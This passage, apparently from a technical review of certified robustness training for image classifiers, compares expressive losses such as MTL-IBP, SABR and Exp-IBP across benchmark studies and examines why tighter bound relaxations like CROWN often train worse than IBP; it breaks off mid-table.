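A sweep over α alone shows only the trade-offs available with the other settings fixed. Kaulen and colleagues varied all the settings together, in 300 training runs per method and benchmark. They used fANOVA to estimate how much of the variation in predicted accuracy each setting explained. α in MTL-IBP and the box size in SABR were highly important on every benchmark, which confirms that they control the trade-off effectively.

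Other settings also affected the trade-off. The training radius and attack radius had a large influence on many benchmarks for both methods, as did the number of attack steps for SABR. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP improved with more warm-up epochs, in which the network trains on the ordinary loss alone. On TinyImageNet, the main differences from earlier MTL-IBP configurations were a smaller α and rescaled perturbation radii. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the best trade-offs require tuning several interacting settings at once. An α that works well with one attack radius or training schedule may therefore work poorly with another, and the best result from varying α with the other settings fixed can be well short of what the same loss can achieve.

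In the same analysis, the weight κ was highly important for IBP and CROWN-IBP, although their losses are not expressive.

### Deeper networks and robustness to attacks

The three convex-combination losses perform similarly on CNN7, but their similarity depends on a shallow network and a training procedure that keeps interval bounds small. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) tried MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP on PreActResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, using the short training schedule common in fast adversarial training. At the start of training, this network's IBP loss was more than 10¹⁰ times that of the shallower convolutional networks. They tuned both losses for IBP-verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Exp-IBP reached almost 20%, while MTL-IBP stayed near zero for every α they tried.

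The difference follows from the formulas. Suppose the adversarial loss is 2.3, which is what random guessing among ten classes gives, and the verified loss is 10¹⁰. With α = 0.1, Exp-IBP is 2.3^0.9 · (10¹⁰)^0.1 ≈ 21. MTL-IBP has a similar value only if α is about 2 · 10⁻⁹. Once the verified loss has fallen to 10, it contributes only 0.00000002 to the MTL-IBP loss, so minimizing that loss does almost nothing to reduce it further. A larger α would make the loss enormous at the start and training unstable. Exp-IBP avoids both problems because, at α = 0.1, reducing the verified loss tenfold lowers the Exp-IBP loss by about 21%, whether the verified loss starts at 10¹⁰ or at 10.

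De Palma, Durand and colleagues mainly aimed for robustness to attacks rather than verified accuracy. Training on single-step attacks can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network withstands those attacks but its accuracy under multi-step attacks falls to almost zero. This happened to PreActResNet18 at 8/255 about halfway through training with FGSM. Adding an IBP component through MTL-IBP or Exp-IBP prevented it, but on SVHN at 12/255, MTL-IBP caused catastrophic overfitting where training on the single-step attack alone did not.

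They also trained CNN7 on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs and measured accuracy under AutoAttack. For Exp-IBP, they used N-FGSM, a single-step attack with added noise, and tuned α for AutoAttack accuracy. PGD-5 and PGD-10 denote adversarial training with five and ten attack steps.

| Training | AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 (%) | AutoAttack accuracy at 24/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76 | 0.23 |
| PGD-5 | 37.32 | 11.47 |
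| PGD-10 | 40.14 | 15.14 |
| Exp-IBP | 38.44 | 14.79 |
| IBP (α = 1) | 29.43 | 16.73 |

At a radius of 24/255, IBP training, which uses no attack, gave the highest accuracy under attack. Tight interval bounds can therefore improve actual robustness as well as make it provable. On CIFAR-100, however, IBP did worse than PGD-10 at this radius (3.78% versus 6.15%).

At 8/255, IBP verified none of the images for the Exp-IBP network with the best AutoAttack accuracy. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues had earlier tuned the same loss on CNN7 for verified accuracy at this radius. They chose α = 0.5, and IBP verified 33.88% of the images. The best α therefore depends on whether the network must withstand known attacks or be formally verified, even when the architecture, dataset and radius are the same.

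## Benchmark comparisons of the losses

De Palma and colleagues propose that expressivity matters and the exact formula does not. If so, expressive losses should beat other losses on the benchmarks and differ little among themselves. Three studies have compared the losses, each using a different method to choose the remaining training settings. De Palma and colleagues tuned their own losses by hand and took most of the other results from earlier papers. Mao, Balauca and Vechev retrained the methods with one code base for CTBench, a library and benchmark they published in 2025. Kaulen and colleagues searched for the whole Pareto front of each method.

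The table gives standard accuracy followed by verified accuracy, in per cent. The entries in the last column are for single networks picked from the fronts.

| Benchmark | Loss | Tuned by hand or from earlier papers | CTBench | Pareto search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-IBP | 80.09 / 63.78 | – | – |
| | Exp-IBP | 80.61 / 61.65 | – | – |
| | MTL-IBP | 80.11 / 63.24 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 |
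| | SABR | 79.89 / 63.28* | 77.86 / 63.61 | 81.96 / 64.11 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 71.52 / 53.97 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| | IBP | 68.06 / 56.18* | 67.49 / 55.99 | 71.40 / 55.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-IBP | 53.71 / 35.27 | – | – |
| | Exp-IBP | 53.97 / 35.04 | – | – |
| | MTL-IBP | 53.35 / 35.44 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |
| | SABR | 52.38 / 35.13 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 46.29 / 33.38 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
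| | IBP | 48.94 / 34.97 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 52.59 / 35.09 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-IBP | 38.61 / 26.39 | – | – |
| | Exp-IBP | 38.71 / 26.18 | – | – |
| | MTL-IBP | 37.56 / 26.09 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 39.75 / 30.67 |
| | SABR | 28.97 / 21.36* | 30.58 / 20.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 25.62 / 17.93 | 28.44 / 22.14 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| | IBP | 25.40 / 19.92* | 26.77 / 19.82 | 32.12 / 21.60 |

(An asterisk marks a network twice as wide as the usual CNN7. The older CROWN-IBP results on CIFAR-10 also come from a different architecture. In the last column, IBP and CROWN-IBP could mix in the clean loss.)

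### Hand-tuned losses against published baselines

In the comparison by De Palma and colleagues, CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR are within about half a point of each other on both standard and verified accuracy at 2/255. The SABR network was twice as wide as the other two, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss. Exp-IBP has the highest standard accuracy of the four, but its verified accuracy is about two points lower than that of CC-IBP.

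The results were very different on TinyImageNet, where CC-IBP beat the best published SABR result by 9.6 points of standard accuracy and 5.0 points of verified accuracy. Since SABR is also expressive, such a large gap would count against the idea that the formula hardly matters. De Palma and colleagues therefore tuned SABR themselves and arrived at the same settings they had chosen for CC-IBP on this dataset. The resulting network, mentioned earlier, had 38.68% standard and 25.85% verified accuracy. It closed the whole gap in standard accuracy and about nine tenths of the gap in verified accuracy, at half the width.

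They also retuned SABR on ImageNet64 and again found it similar to their own three losses, which had reached 19.62% to 22.73% standard accuracy and 11.87% to 13.30% verified accuracy. Among the older baselines, CROWN-IBP reached 16.23% standard and 8.73% verified accuracy, and IBP, from 2018, reached 15.96% and 6.13%.

The SABR result supports one half of the hypothesis by showing that four expressive losses perform alike when the same people tune them. It weakens the evidence for the other half by showing that a method's settings can make its published number almost ten points too low. De Palma and colleagues did not retune IBP or CROWN-IBP in the same way, so the expressive losses' large lead over these two methods could be partly due to better tuning.

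AdvIBP, published by Fan and Li in 2021, is another case where the effect of training settings looked like a property of the loss. Their baseline was the MTL-IBP loss with equal weights, and IBP verified only 26.22% of the CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255 for the network trained with it. AdvIBP replaced the weighted sum with an optimiser that handles the gradients of the two losses separately, and reached 47.14% standard and 33.43% verified accuracy.

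With De Palma and colleagues' training procedure, the plain sum did better than AdvIBP even when IBP was the only verifier, at about 34.6%. At 2/255, the plain sum with a small α beat AdvIBP by about 21 points in standard accuracy and 15 in verified accuracy. Training took about a thirtieth as long, although the two groups used different hardware. The baseline's earlier poor result was therefore more likely due to its training scheme than to combining the losses in a weighted sum.

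### One code base for all methods

CTBench was an attempt to remove such differences. According to Kaulen and colleagues, it runs a grid search for each method, with up to 250 evaluations, over settings designed separately for each dataset and radius, and keeps the configuration with the highest verified accuracy.

Under this criterion, MTL-IBP at 2/255 gained 1.2 points of verified accuracy over the hand-tuned network but lost 1.3 points of standard accuracy. De Palma and colleagues had tuned for the sum of the two accuracies, so the two networks reflect different tuning preferences, and neither is better on both measures. SABR's standard accuracy also fell relative to the original publication, from 79.24% to 77.86%, while its verified accuracy rose from 62.84% to 63.61%.

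The newer losses kept their advantage at small radii. At 2/255, MTL-IBP was still 11 points ahead of IBP in standard accuracy and 8 points ahead in verified accuracy. At 8/255, however, verified accuracy was almost the same for all the losses except CROWN-IBP, which was clearly lower. IBP reached 35.28%, SABR 35.34% and MTL-IBP 35.41%. The better of TAPS and STAPS, which run attacks inside the network, reached 35.25%. The newer losses still had an advantage in standard accuracy at this radius, with MTL-IBP almost six points ahead of IBP.

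CTBench's common code base and systematic search did not guarantee well-tuned networks. Its SABR network on TinyImageNet has 30.58% standard and 20.96% verified accuracy, far below what De Palma and colleagues had already achieved with hand tuning. A search for high verified accuracy should have selected their settings, so the grid probably did not include anything close to them. On this dataset, MTL-IBP seems about seven points better than SABR in verified accuracy based on CTBench alone, but only a quarter of a point better based on the hand-tuned networks alone.

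### Searching for whole Pareto fronts

Kaulen and colleagues argue that comparing single networks is misleading because the choice of trade-off is part of the result, so they compared fronts instead. For each method, they ran three independent searches of 100 trials, training one network with one combination of settings in each trial. MTL-IBP had 14 adjustable settings, including the optimiser, the learning rate, the lengths of the training phases and the radii for the attack and the bounds.

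Each run starts with ten random combinations. Two statistical models, one for standard accuracy and one for verified accuracy, then predict how untried combinations would perform and how uncertain those predictions are. The search scores a front by the area of all accuracy pairs that at least one network on it matches or beats. It trains the combination with the largest expected increase in this area, updates the models and repeats. To avoid wasting trials on extreme networks, the search counts only those that reach minimum accuracies, which at 2/255 are 60% standard and 40% verified.

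Branch-and-bound would have been too slow to run on every trial, so the search used faster, incomplete verifiers: first IBP, then a hybrid of IBP and CROWN on the images that IBP could not verify, and finally CROWN. After the search, Kaulen and colleagues merged the three fronts, grouped networks with nearly identical accuracies and kept one from each group. They ran branch-and-bound only on the networks they kept, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

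Nearly all published results fell below the new fronts. At 2/255, one SABR network reached 81.96% standard and 64.11% verified accuracy, 2.7 and 1.3 points higher than in the original publication. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP reached 39.75% standard accuracy, about two points above the hand-tuned network, and 30.67% verified accuracy, about three points above CTBench. The older methods also improved. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP trailed MTL-IBP by 9.3 points of verified accuracy in the first comparison, but by 3.6 points after both had gone through the same search. Part of this change may come from the newer architecture.

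At 8/255, the search mostly found networks with the same verified accuracy as before and somewhat higher standard accuracy. MTL-IBP had the best verified accuracy in the reported configurations, 35.74%, compared with 34.97% for IBP training in 2021. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at this radius has stalled.

### SABR, MTL-IBP and the other two expressive losses

Kaulen and colleagues recommend SABR for high standard accuracy and MTL-IBP for high verified accuracy at small radii. The pattern is clearest on TinyImageNet, where SABR reaches 42.10% standard accuracy with 27.42% verified accuracy, while no model on the MTL-IBP front exceeds 39.80% standard accuracy. The best verified accuracy is 30.67% for MTL-IBP and 28.86% for SABR.

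On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the pattern is much weaker. The highest verified accuracies are 64.61% for MTL-IBP and 64.49% for SABR, a difference of 12 images out of 10,000. SABR has a larger advantage among the networks with higher standard accuracy, where its network with 81.96% standard and 64.11% verified accuracy beats the MTL-IBP network with 81.54% and 62.82% on both measures.

Some of SABR's advantage in standard accuracy may come from the search limits, which allowed no α below 0.001 for MTL-IBP. Both reported MTL-IBP networks on TinyImageNet have α = 0.001, and so does the one with the highest standard accuracy at 2/255. A smaller α usually raises standard accuracy, so the MTL-IBP fronts might have extended to higher standard accuracy with a lower limit. SABR's box fraction has the same lower limit, but the values chosen at 2/255 were well above it, between 0.012 and 0.029.

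Kaulen and colleagues also ran the search for CC-IBP and Exp-IBP on CIFAR-10, using only incomplete verification. At 2/255, CC-IBP and MTL-IBP performed about equally well, with CC-IBP slightly better at high standard accuracy and MTL-IBP at high verified accuracy. Exp-IBP was slightly worse. At 8/255, all three were close, with MTL-IBP a little ahead throughout.

The result for Exp-IBP at 2/255 may understate its performance. In the networks that De Palma and colleagues trained, branch-and-bound raised verified accuracy over the incomplete verifiers by 13.8 points for Exp-IBP, 11.9 for MTL-IBP and 11.4 for CC-IBP. Leaving out branch-and-bound therefore lowers Exp-IBP's verified accuracy by about two points relative to the others.

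### How far the small differences can be trusted

Each trial in the search trained one network from one random seed, so with 300 trials per method, some networks will land on the front by luck. Kaulen and colleagues retrained the networks on the 2/255 fronts with three seeds each. The standard deviations were at most about 0.5 points, and after averaging, some networks no longer belonged on a front because others were better on both measures. The researchers treat only differences above 0.5 points as significant. By this standard, SABR and MTL-IBP are tied on verified accuracy at 2/255.

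Variation between runs can also be larger. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, three runs of MTL-IBP at 8/255 had a standard deviation of 0.68 points in standard accuracy and 0.90 points in verified accuracy. The differences in verified accuracy among IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP at this radius are all smaller than 0.90 points.

Using fast, incomplete verifiers during the search adds another source of error at small radii. Kaulen and colleagues checked whether incomplete verification and branch-and-bound rank the networks on a front in the same order. At 8/255 the rank correlations were between 0.84 and 1. At 2/255 the correlation was 0.67 for SABR and 0.33 for MTL-IBP, and for SABR on TinyImageNet it was 0.39. Each front had at most 13 networks, and networks on a front resemble each other more than randomly chosen ones do, which lowers the correlation. Still, the search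 may have discarded MTL-IBP networks that branch-and-bound would have verified well.

The branch-and-bound time limit matters less for the comparison, because longer limits raise the verified accuracy of all networks but rarely change their order. On CIFAR-10, a limit of 100 seconds per image gave nearly the same fronts as 1,000 seconds and reduced the total verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 from 1,311 to 208 hours.

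Results also depend on the code base. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained several published configurations in their own library, incomplete verification of MTL-IBP at 8/255 gave 32.33% instead of 34.64%. This drop of 2.3 points is larger than most differences between losses at that radius. Kaulen and colleagues call the differences from the original results negligible, which is fair for MTL-IBP at 2/255 (50.09% instead of 51.35%) but not at 8/255.

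All three studies chose their settings on the test images, which inflates the results. To measure the effect, Kaulen and colleagues repeated the search on CIFAR-10, choosing the settings on a random fifth of the training images that they had set aside, and then evaluated the chosen networks on the test set. At 2/255, the new front was worse than the original one for every method, and at 8/255 it was worse almost everywhere. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance. If the networks also had a fifth fewer images to learn from, that would account for part of the drop.

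The inflation probably grows with the amount of tuning. De Palma and colleagues tried only five values of α per radius in their experiment with held-out images. For CC-IBP, this selected the same values, 0.01 and 0.5, as tuning on the test images. After retraining on all the training images, the accuracies were within 0.2 points of the original results. Choosing among five values leaves little room to fit the test set by accident, much less than 300 trials with 14 settings. Even for hand-tuned networks, the experiment does not measure the full effect, because its other settings came from earlier tuning on the test set.

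Differences in random seeds and test-set tuning cannot explain the large gaps, because all methods went through the same procedure. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, for example, IBP is eight or nine points behind MTL-IBP on both standard and verified robust accuracy.

### Settings that changed along with the loss

The improvements from the search show how much of a reported result can come from settings other than the loss. The table compares two MTL-IBP configurations on each of two benchmarks. The radius factors multiply the evaluation radius, although the factor for the attack may multiply the enlarged training radius instead.

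| Setting | 2/255, by hand | 2/255, by search | TinyImageNet, by hand | TinyImageNet, by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Attack steps | 8 | 9 | 1 | 7 |
| Factor for the attack radius | 2.1 | 2.28 | 1 | 2.28 |
| Factor for the IBP radius | 1 | 1.17 | 1 | 1.30 |
| Weight of the ℓ₁ penalty | 3 · 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 · 10⁻⁶ | 5 · 10⁻⁵ | 7.3 · 10⁻⁶ |
| Warm-up epochs | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
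| Optimiser | Adam | RAdam | Adam | RAdam |
| Batch size | 128 | 512 | 128 | 512 |
| Standard / verified accuracy (%) | 80.11 / 63.24 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 37.56 / 26.09 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

At 2/255, the search found nearly the same recipe that De Palma and colleagues had found by hand, and results improved only slightly. On TinyImageNet, it changed almost all of the recipe. Verified accuracy there rose by 4.6 points even though the loss formula stayed the same, which is about 15 times the difference between CC-IBP and MTL-IBP in the original comparison.

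The attack is a likely cause of much of the gain. On TinyImageNet, De Palma and colleagues used a single attack step at the evaluation radius, whereas the search selected seven steps at more than twice that radius, similar to the settings for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Training against larger perturbations leaves a safety margin at the smaller radius, which also makes proofs easier. The number of steps alone has a modest effect. In De Palma and colleagues' ablation on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, replacing one step with eight raised the verified accuracy of MTL-IBP from 62.67% to 63.24%.

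The ℓ₁ penalty, which adds the absolute size of the weights to the loss, seems less important than it once did. De Palma and colleagues raised it fifty-fold when they retuned SABR on TinyImageNet, but the search found better SABR networks with a penalty only a fifth to an eighth as large as theirs. The improvement therefore did not require a very strong penalty, and more likely came from the smaller boxes that both groups chose.

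In the search, IBP gave better trade-offs when more weight was kept on the clean loss and the warm-up and ramp-up phases were longer than in earlier work. Later papers had dropped the gradual transition from the clean loss to the verified loss as unnecessary. Kaulen and colleagues think this was a mistake that made the older methods look worse than they are.

Comparisons across studies also confound the loss with the optimiser and batch size. Earlier work used Adam throughout, but the search selected RAdam, a variant that adjusts the step size early in training, for every reported MTL-IBP and SABR network at 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues also used a larger batch size to make better use of their hardware, even though they found in preliminary experiments that it hurts performance.

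Kaulen and colleagues also tested how much of the trade-off α alone can cover. They took the MTL-IBP configurations of De Palma and colleagues for CIFAR-10 and trained 20 networks per radius, varying only α, from 10⁻⁶ to 1. At 8/255, the resulting front was about as good as the one from the full search, judged by incomplete verification. At 2/255, the full search did better in places. So a single parameter can cover most of the trade-off, as the idea of an expressive loss suggests, provided the other hyperparameters are already well tuned.

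### What the fronts say about expressivity

The joint fronts of all methods allow a more direct test of the hypothesis. IBP and CROWN-IBP, which are not expressive, contribute to the joint front at 8/255 but not at 2/255 or on TinyImageNet.

At radius 8/255, these older methods are on the front mainly where standard accuracy is high. IBP reached 62.20% standard accuracy with 28.33% verified, and CROWN-IBP reached 61.43% with 28.72%. The highest standard accuracy on the MTL-IBP front was 58.82%, with 32.55% verified. At about 35% verified accuracy, SABR and MTL-IBP are still better, but only by about two points of standard accuracy. On MNIST at radius 0.3, IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP all contribute to the front, and IBP has the highest verified accuracy, 94.00%.

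At small radii the pattern agrees with the hypothesis, but unlike IBP and CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP also train on adversarial examples. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of these examples from the effect of expressivity.

Comparing IBP with MTL-IBP nearly isolates the effect of the attack, since mixing the IBP loss with the clean loss is equivalent to MTL-IBP without a real attack. The two methods went through the same search, and apart from the attack and its settings, they differ mainly in how the weights change during training. The benefit of the attack for the networks in the first table and those for MNIST is as follows:

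| Benchmark | Gain in standard accuracy (points) | Gain in verified accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 7.6 | 9.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

The difference between radii fits the earlier finding that branch-and-bound needs only a tiny weight on the IBP loss at small radii but a large one at large radii. At a small radius, training on attacks can therefore provide most of the robustness while reducing accuracy only moderately. Without an attack, all the robustness has to come from the IBP loss, which then needs a much larger weight and reduces accuracy more. At a large radius, the IBP loss provides most of the robustness anyway, so the attack adds little.

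De Palma and colleagues' experiments without an attack fit this explanation for both MTL-IBP and CC-IBP. Omitting the attack lowered MTL-IBP's verified accuracy by about 27 points at 2/255, but by only 1.8 points at 8/255.

The best configurations also do not strictly satisfy the definition, because the attack can leave the region on which IBP computes its bounds. In the reported MTL-IBP configurations for 2/255 and TinyImageNet, the attack radius is well above the IBP radius. On TinyImageNet, the configuration found by search outperforms the hand-tuned one even though only the hand-tuned one satisfies the definition. At 8/255, where the reported MTL-IBP networks satisfy it, the advantage over IBP is small. These results support the looser claim that combining attacks with interval bounds in an adjustable proportion works well at small radii, but they provide no evidence that the definition's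 exact conditions matter.

### Adversarial distillation

A better test would use a loss that relies on attacks but is not expressive. TAPS and STAPS are partial examples, because even their most pessimistic setting handles part of the network with attacks and so does not reach the verified loss. In CTBench, the better of the two reached 77.05% standard accuracy at 2/255 and 64.21% verified accuracy, the latter within 0.2 points of MTL-IBP. On TinyImageNet it was far behind MTL-IBP, with 30.63% standard and 22.31% verified accuracy.

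*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (June 2026) provides a clearer case. Its method, AD-CERT, starts from a teacher, a CNN7 network that has already gone through adversarial training. The student has the same architecture and minimises

L = (1 − α) · KL(teacher on the clean image ‖ student on the attacked image) + α · L_ver.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's class probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they agree. The formula is the same as MTL-IBP's, except that the student learns to imitate the teacher's probabilities under attack instead of the correct label.

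With this small change, the combined loss no longer meets the definition. Suppose there are two classes and the teacher gives the correct one a probability of 0.8. If the student also gives it 0.8 on the attacked image, the divergence is 0, although the adversarial loss is 0.22. If the student gives it 0.99, the adversarial loss is 0.01, but the divergence is 0.43. With a verified loss of 0.05 and α = 0.5, the combined loss would then be 0.24, well above the verified loss, which should be its upper limit.

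The adversarial loss keeps falling as the margin of the correct class grows, whereas the divergence is lowest at a finite margin, here log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39, and rises beyond it. The paper suggests that this gives a smoother training objective.

AD-CERT reached 79.21% standard and 65.08% verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 53.69% and 35.84% at 8/255, and 40.06% and 28.19% on TinyImageNet. The paper claims the best verified accuracy for ReLU networks on all its benchmarks, but it compares its results with CTBench and not with the fronts of Kaulen and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, its networks are competitive with those fronts, with about half a point more verified accuracy at 2/255 than the best MTL-IBP network. On TinyImageNet, however, the SABR network is better on both measures, with 40.61% standard and 28.86% verified accuracy, and MTL-IBP has 2.5 points more verified accuracy than AD-CERT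 at nearly the same standard accuracy.

The paper also compares AD-CERT with CC-DIST, the method from De Palma's 2026 paper that adds a feature-matching term to CC-IBP. Both parts of CC-DIST are expressive. With the same teachers, code and main settings, it had higher standard accuracy than AD-CERT on every benchmark and lower verified accuracy. The largest difference was at 2/255, where CC-DIST reached 81.04% standard and 59.80% verified accuracy, compared with 79.21% and 65.20% for AD-CERT. The paper concludes that tying distillation closely to the definition of expressivity may not improve verifiability.

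The inference is weak because CC-DIST did much better in its own publication, with 81.55% standard and 64.60% verified robust accuracy. Both versions use the same values for α and the ℓ₁ penalty, and according to the paper, the main remaining difference is the teacher. The two versions differ by 4.8 points, almost as much as the 5.4 points between the two methods in the controlled comparison. On TinyImageNet, the published CC-DIST network is better than the SABR network on both measures, with 43.78% and 27.88% compared to 42.10% and 27.42%.

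At 8/255, AD-CERT's advantage is small but fairly stable. Over three seeds it averaged 53.76% standard and 35.78% verified accuracy, with standard deviations of 0.09 and 0.15. MTL-IBP averaged 53.54% and 35.05%, but the 0.73-point difference in verified accuracy is smaller than the standard deviation of the MTL-IBP runs. Replacing the adversarially trained teacher with an ordinarily trained one reduced verified accuracy by only about half a point, so most of AD-CERT's performance does not depend on the teacher's robustness.

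The same experiments also measure what is lost by adding the IBP term, by comparing students trained with the distillation term alone to students trained with both terms, all using the same teacher.

| Radius | Network | Standard accuracy (%) | Under AutoAttack (%) | Verified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 |
| 2/255 | Distillation only | 88.64 | 73.62 | – |
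| 2/255 | Distillation and IBP | 79.21 | 68.38 | 65.20 |
| 8/255 | Teacher | 78.95 | 42.48 | – |
| 8/255 | Distillation only | 77.08 | 41.64 | – |
| 8/255 | Distillation and IBP | 53.49 | 36.46 | 35.60 |

(For the teacher at 2/255, the verifier could not finish a proof for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.)

At 8/255, adding the IBP term lowers standard accuracy by almost 24 points and accuracy under attack by five points. Both students have the same architecture, teacher and attack part of the loss. Within any one column of the first table, the four expressive losses differ by at most about 1.6 points of standard accuracy at this radius, so the choice among them matters far less than whether the loss includes interval bounds.

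## Experiments that vary the bounding method

Including interval bounds in the training loss lowers accuracy, possibly because the bounds are loose. If so, replacing IBP with a tighter method should make this drop smaller.

### Linear bounds on a ReLU

IBP tracks only the range of each neuron. Linear relaxations also track how a neuron depends on its input, by enclosing the ReLU between two straight lines. Only unstable ReLUs, whose input v ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, need these lines. A stable ReLU always outputs 0 or always outputs v, so it needs no approximation.

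For an unstable ReLU, the upper line connects the two ends of the graph:

ReLU(v) ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l)

The lower line differs between methods. Wong and Kolter, in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017), use a line through the origin with the same slope as the upper one. CROWN, from *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), chooses the lower line separately for each neuron. For a ReLU, it uses 0 if |l| is at least u and v otherwise, whichever leaves less area between the upper and lower lines.

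Suppose v ranges from −1 to 3, and the next layer computes ReLU(v) − v. (A ReLU network can pass v through a second neuron that is always active.) The true range of the result is 0 to 1.

| Method | Lower bound on ReLU(v) | Upper bound on ReLU(v) | Bounds on ReLU(v) − v |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0 | 3 | −3 and 4 |
| Wong–Kolter | 0.75v | 0.75v + 0.75 | −0.75 and 1 |
| CROWN | v | 0.75v + 0.75 | 0 and 1 |

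IBP combines the smallest ReLU(v) with the largest v, although they occur at different inputs. With linear bounds, most of the dependence on v cancels before the verifier looks for the worst input. In a deep network, the verifier works backward from the output, layer by layer, and replaces each neuron with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its coefficient. When only the pixels remain, it inserts their worst values.

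CROWN can give looser bounds than IBP. Its lower line for ReLU(v) is −1 at v = −1, so if the output were ReLU(v) alone, CROWN would give a lower bound of −1, while IBP would give the exact bound of 0.

The lines depend on l and u, so CROWN repeats the backward calculation for every hidden layer, and the amount of computation grows with the square of the network's depth. CROWN-IBP gets l and u from IBP and runs the backward calculation only once, from the output, so its computation grows linearly with depth. In this section, CROWN-IBP refers only to these bounds unless stated otherwise.

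### The paradox of certified training

Training with tighter bounds often gives lower verified accuracy than training with IBP. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) compared five relaxations on small networks with three to five layers. One of them, hBox, uses IBP's constant bounds for unstable ReLUs but tracks the linear dependence everywhere else. They measured each relaxation's tightness as the area under its curve of verified accuracy across 100 radii, using the same ordinarily trained MNIST network for all five. They then trained new networks with each relaxation and verified each network with the relaxation used to train it.

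| Relaxation | Tightness | Verified after training, MNIST at 0.3 (%) | Verified after training, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4 | 24.3 |
| Wong–Kolter | 3.00 | 69.8 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 | out of memory |

Some of the deficit on MNIST may come from the verifier, since the Wong–Kolter network had 87.0% adversarial accuracy but the best of the five relaxations verified only 74.0% of the images. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, removed this uncertainty by verifying with branch-and-bound. On the tiny CNN3 network, at the same radius on MNIST, verified accuracy was 77.23% with IBP training and 66.69% with CROWN training. The CROWN network's adversarial accuracy was 66.70%, so it was actually less robust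 than the IBP network.

hBox bounds are never looser than IBP bounds on the same network, so, as Jovanović and colleagues point out, the best verified accuracy attainable with hBox is at least as high as with IBP. On the IBP-trained MNIST network, hBox also verified 86.8% of the images, three percentage points more than on the network trained with hBox. The architecture can therefore represent a network with higher verified accuracy under hBox than the one hBox training produced. However, training minimises cross-entropy on the training images, so even a perfect optimiser might not have found the network with the highest verified accuracy on test images.

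### Discontinuous and sensitive bounds

Jovanović and colleagues attribute the paradox to two properties of the tighter relaxations that make gradient descent difficult. The first is discontinuity, where a tiny change in a weight makes the bound jump. One example is a network that computes ReLU(x + w) + 1 for x between −1 and 1, where w is the only weight. For any w between −1 and 1, the true minimum output is 1, and IBP computes it exactly. CROWN also gives 1 when w is at most 0, because it uses 0 as the lower line. As soon as w is positive, CROWN switches to the other line, and its lower bound drops to w.

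If the output is a margin, training pushes this bound up. At w = 0.01, CROWN's bound is 0.01, and its gradient points towards a larger w. Lowering w by 0.01 would make the bound jump to 1, but the gradient does not reflect this jump. hBox has similar jumps where a ReLU becomes stable. IBP and Wong–Kolter bounds are always continuous.

The other property is sensitivity, which describes how complicated the bound can be as a function of the weights. If the first-layer weights move a distance δ along a line, IBP's bounds change piecewise linearly with δ. In the Wong–Kolter and CROWN relaxations, the slope u/(u − l) is a ratio, and these ratios multiply from layer to layer, so the bound can be a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 2 · 3^B · M^(B+1), where M is the number of neurons per layer and B is the number of ReLU layers after the first. For a five-layer dense network with 400 neurons per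 layer, this is more than 10¹². This is a worst-case limit, but functions of high degree can have many poor local optima. Of the five relaxations, only IBP is both continuous and insensitive.

The five relaxations also differ in many other ways, so their ranking alone is weak evidence. A more direct test compared loosened versions of IBP on MNIST. One version widened each interval by 2 on both sides before every ReLU. The others widened it by an amount that jumped between 0 and 2 as the interval's ends moved, which made them discontinuous but never looser than the first. Verified accuracy was 73.4% with the first version and 78.3% with the discontinuous version that had the fewest jumps, so the gain in tightness outweighed the harm from discontinuity. Making the jumps 300 times as frequent reduced verified accuracy to 24.9%. Because the average widening stayed about the same, this is good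 evidence that discontinuities can ruin training, at least when there are many of them.

Jovanović and colleagues tried to repair the existing relaxations, but none of their variants did better than IBP. For example, always using the same lower line for unstable ReLUs removes CROWN's switch between lower lines, but creates a new jump where a ReLU becomes stable. Removing that jump as well makes the bounds much looser.

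### Smoothness and the perturbation radius

The paradox mainly occurs at large radii. Lee, Lee and colleagues trained a shallow CIFAR-10 network at each of five radii and verified each network with the bounds used to train it (*Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, 2021). The table gives verified accuracy in per cent, converted from their error rates.

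| Radius | IBP | CROWN-IBP | Wong–Kolter | Lee and colleagues' method |
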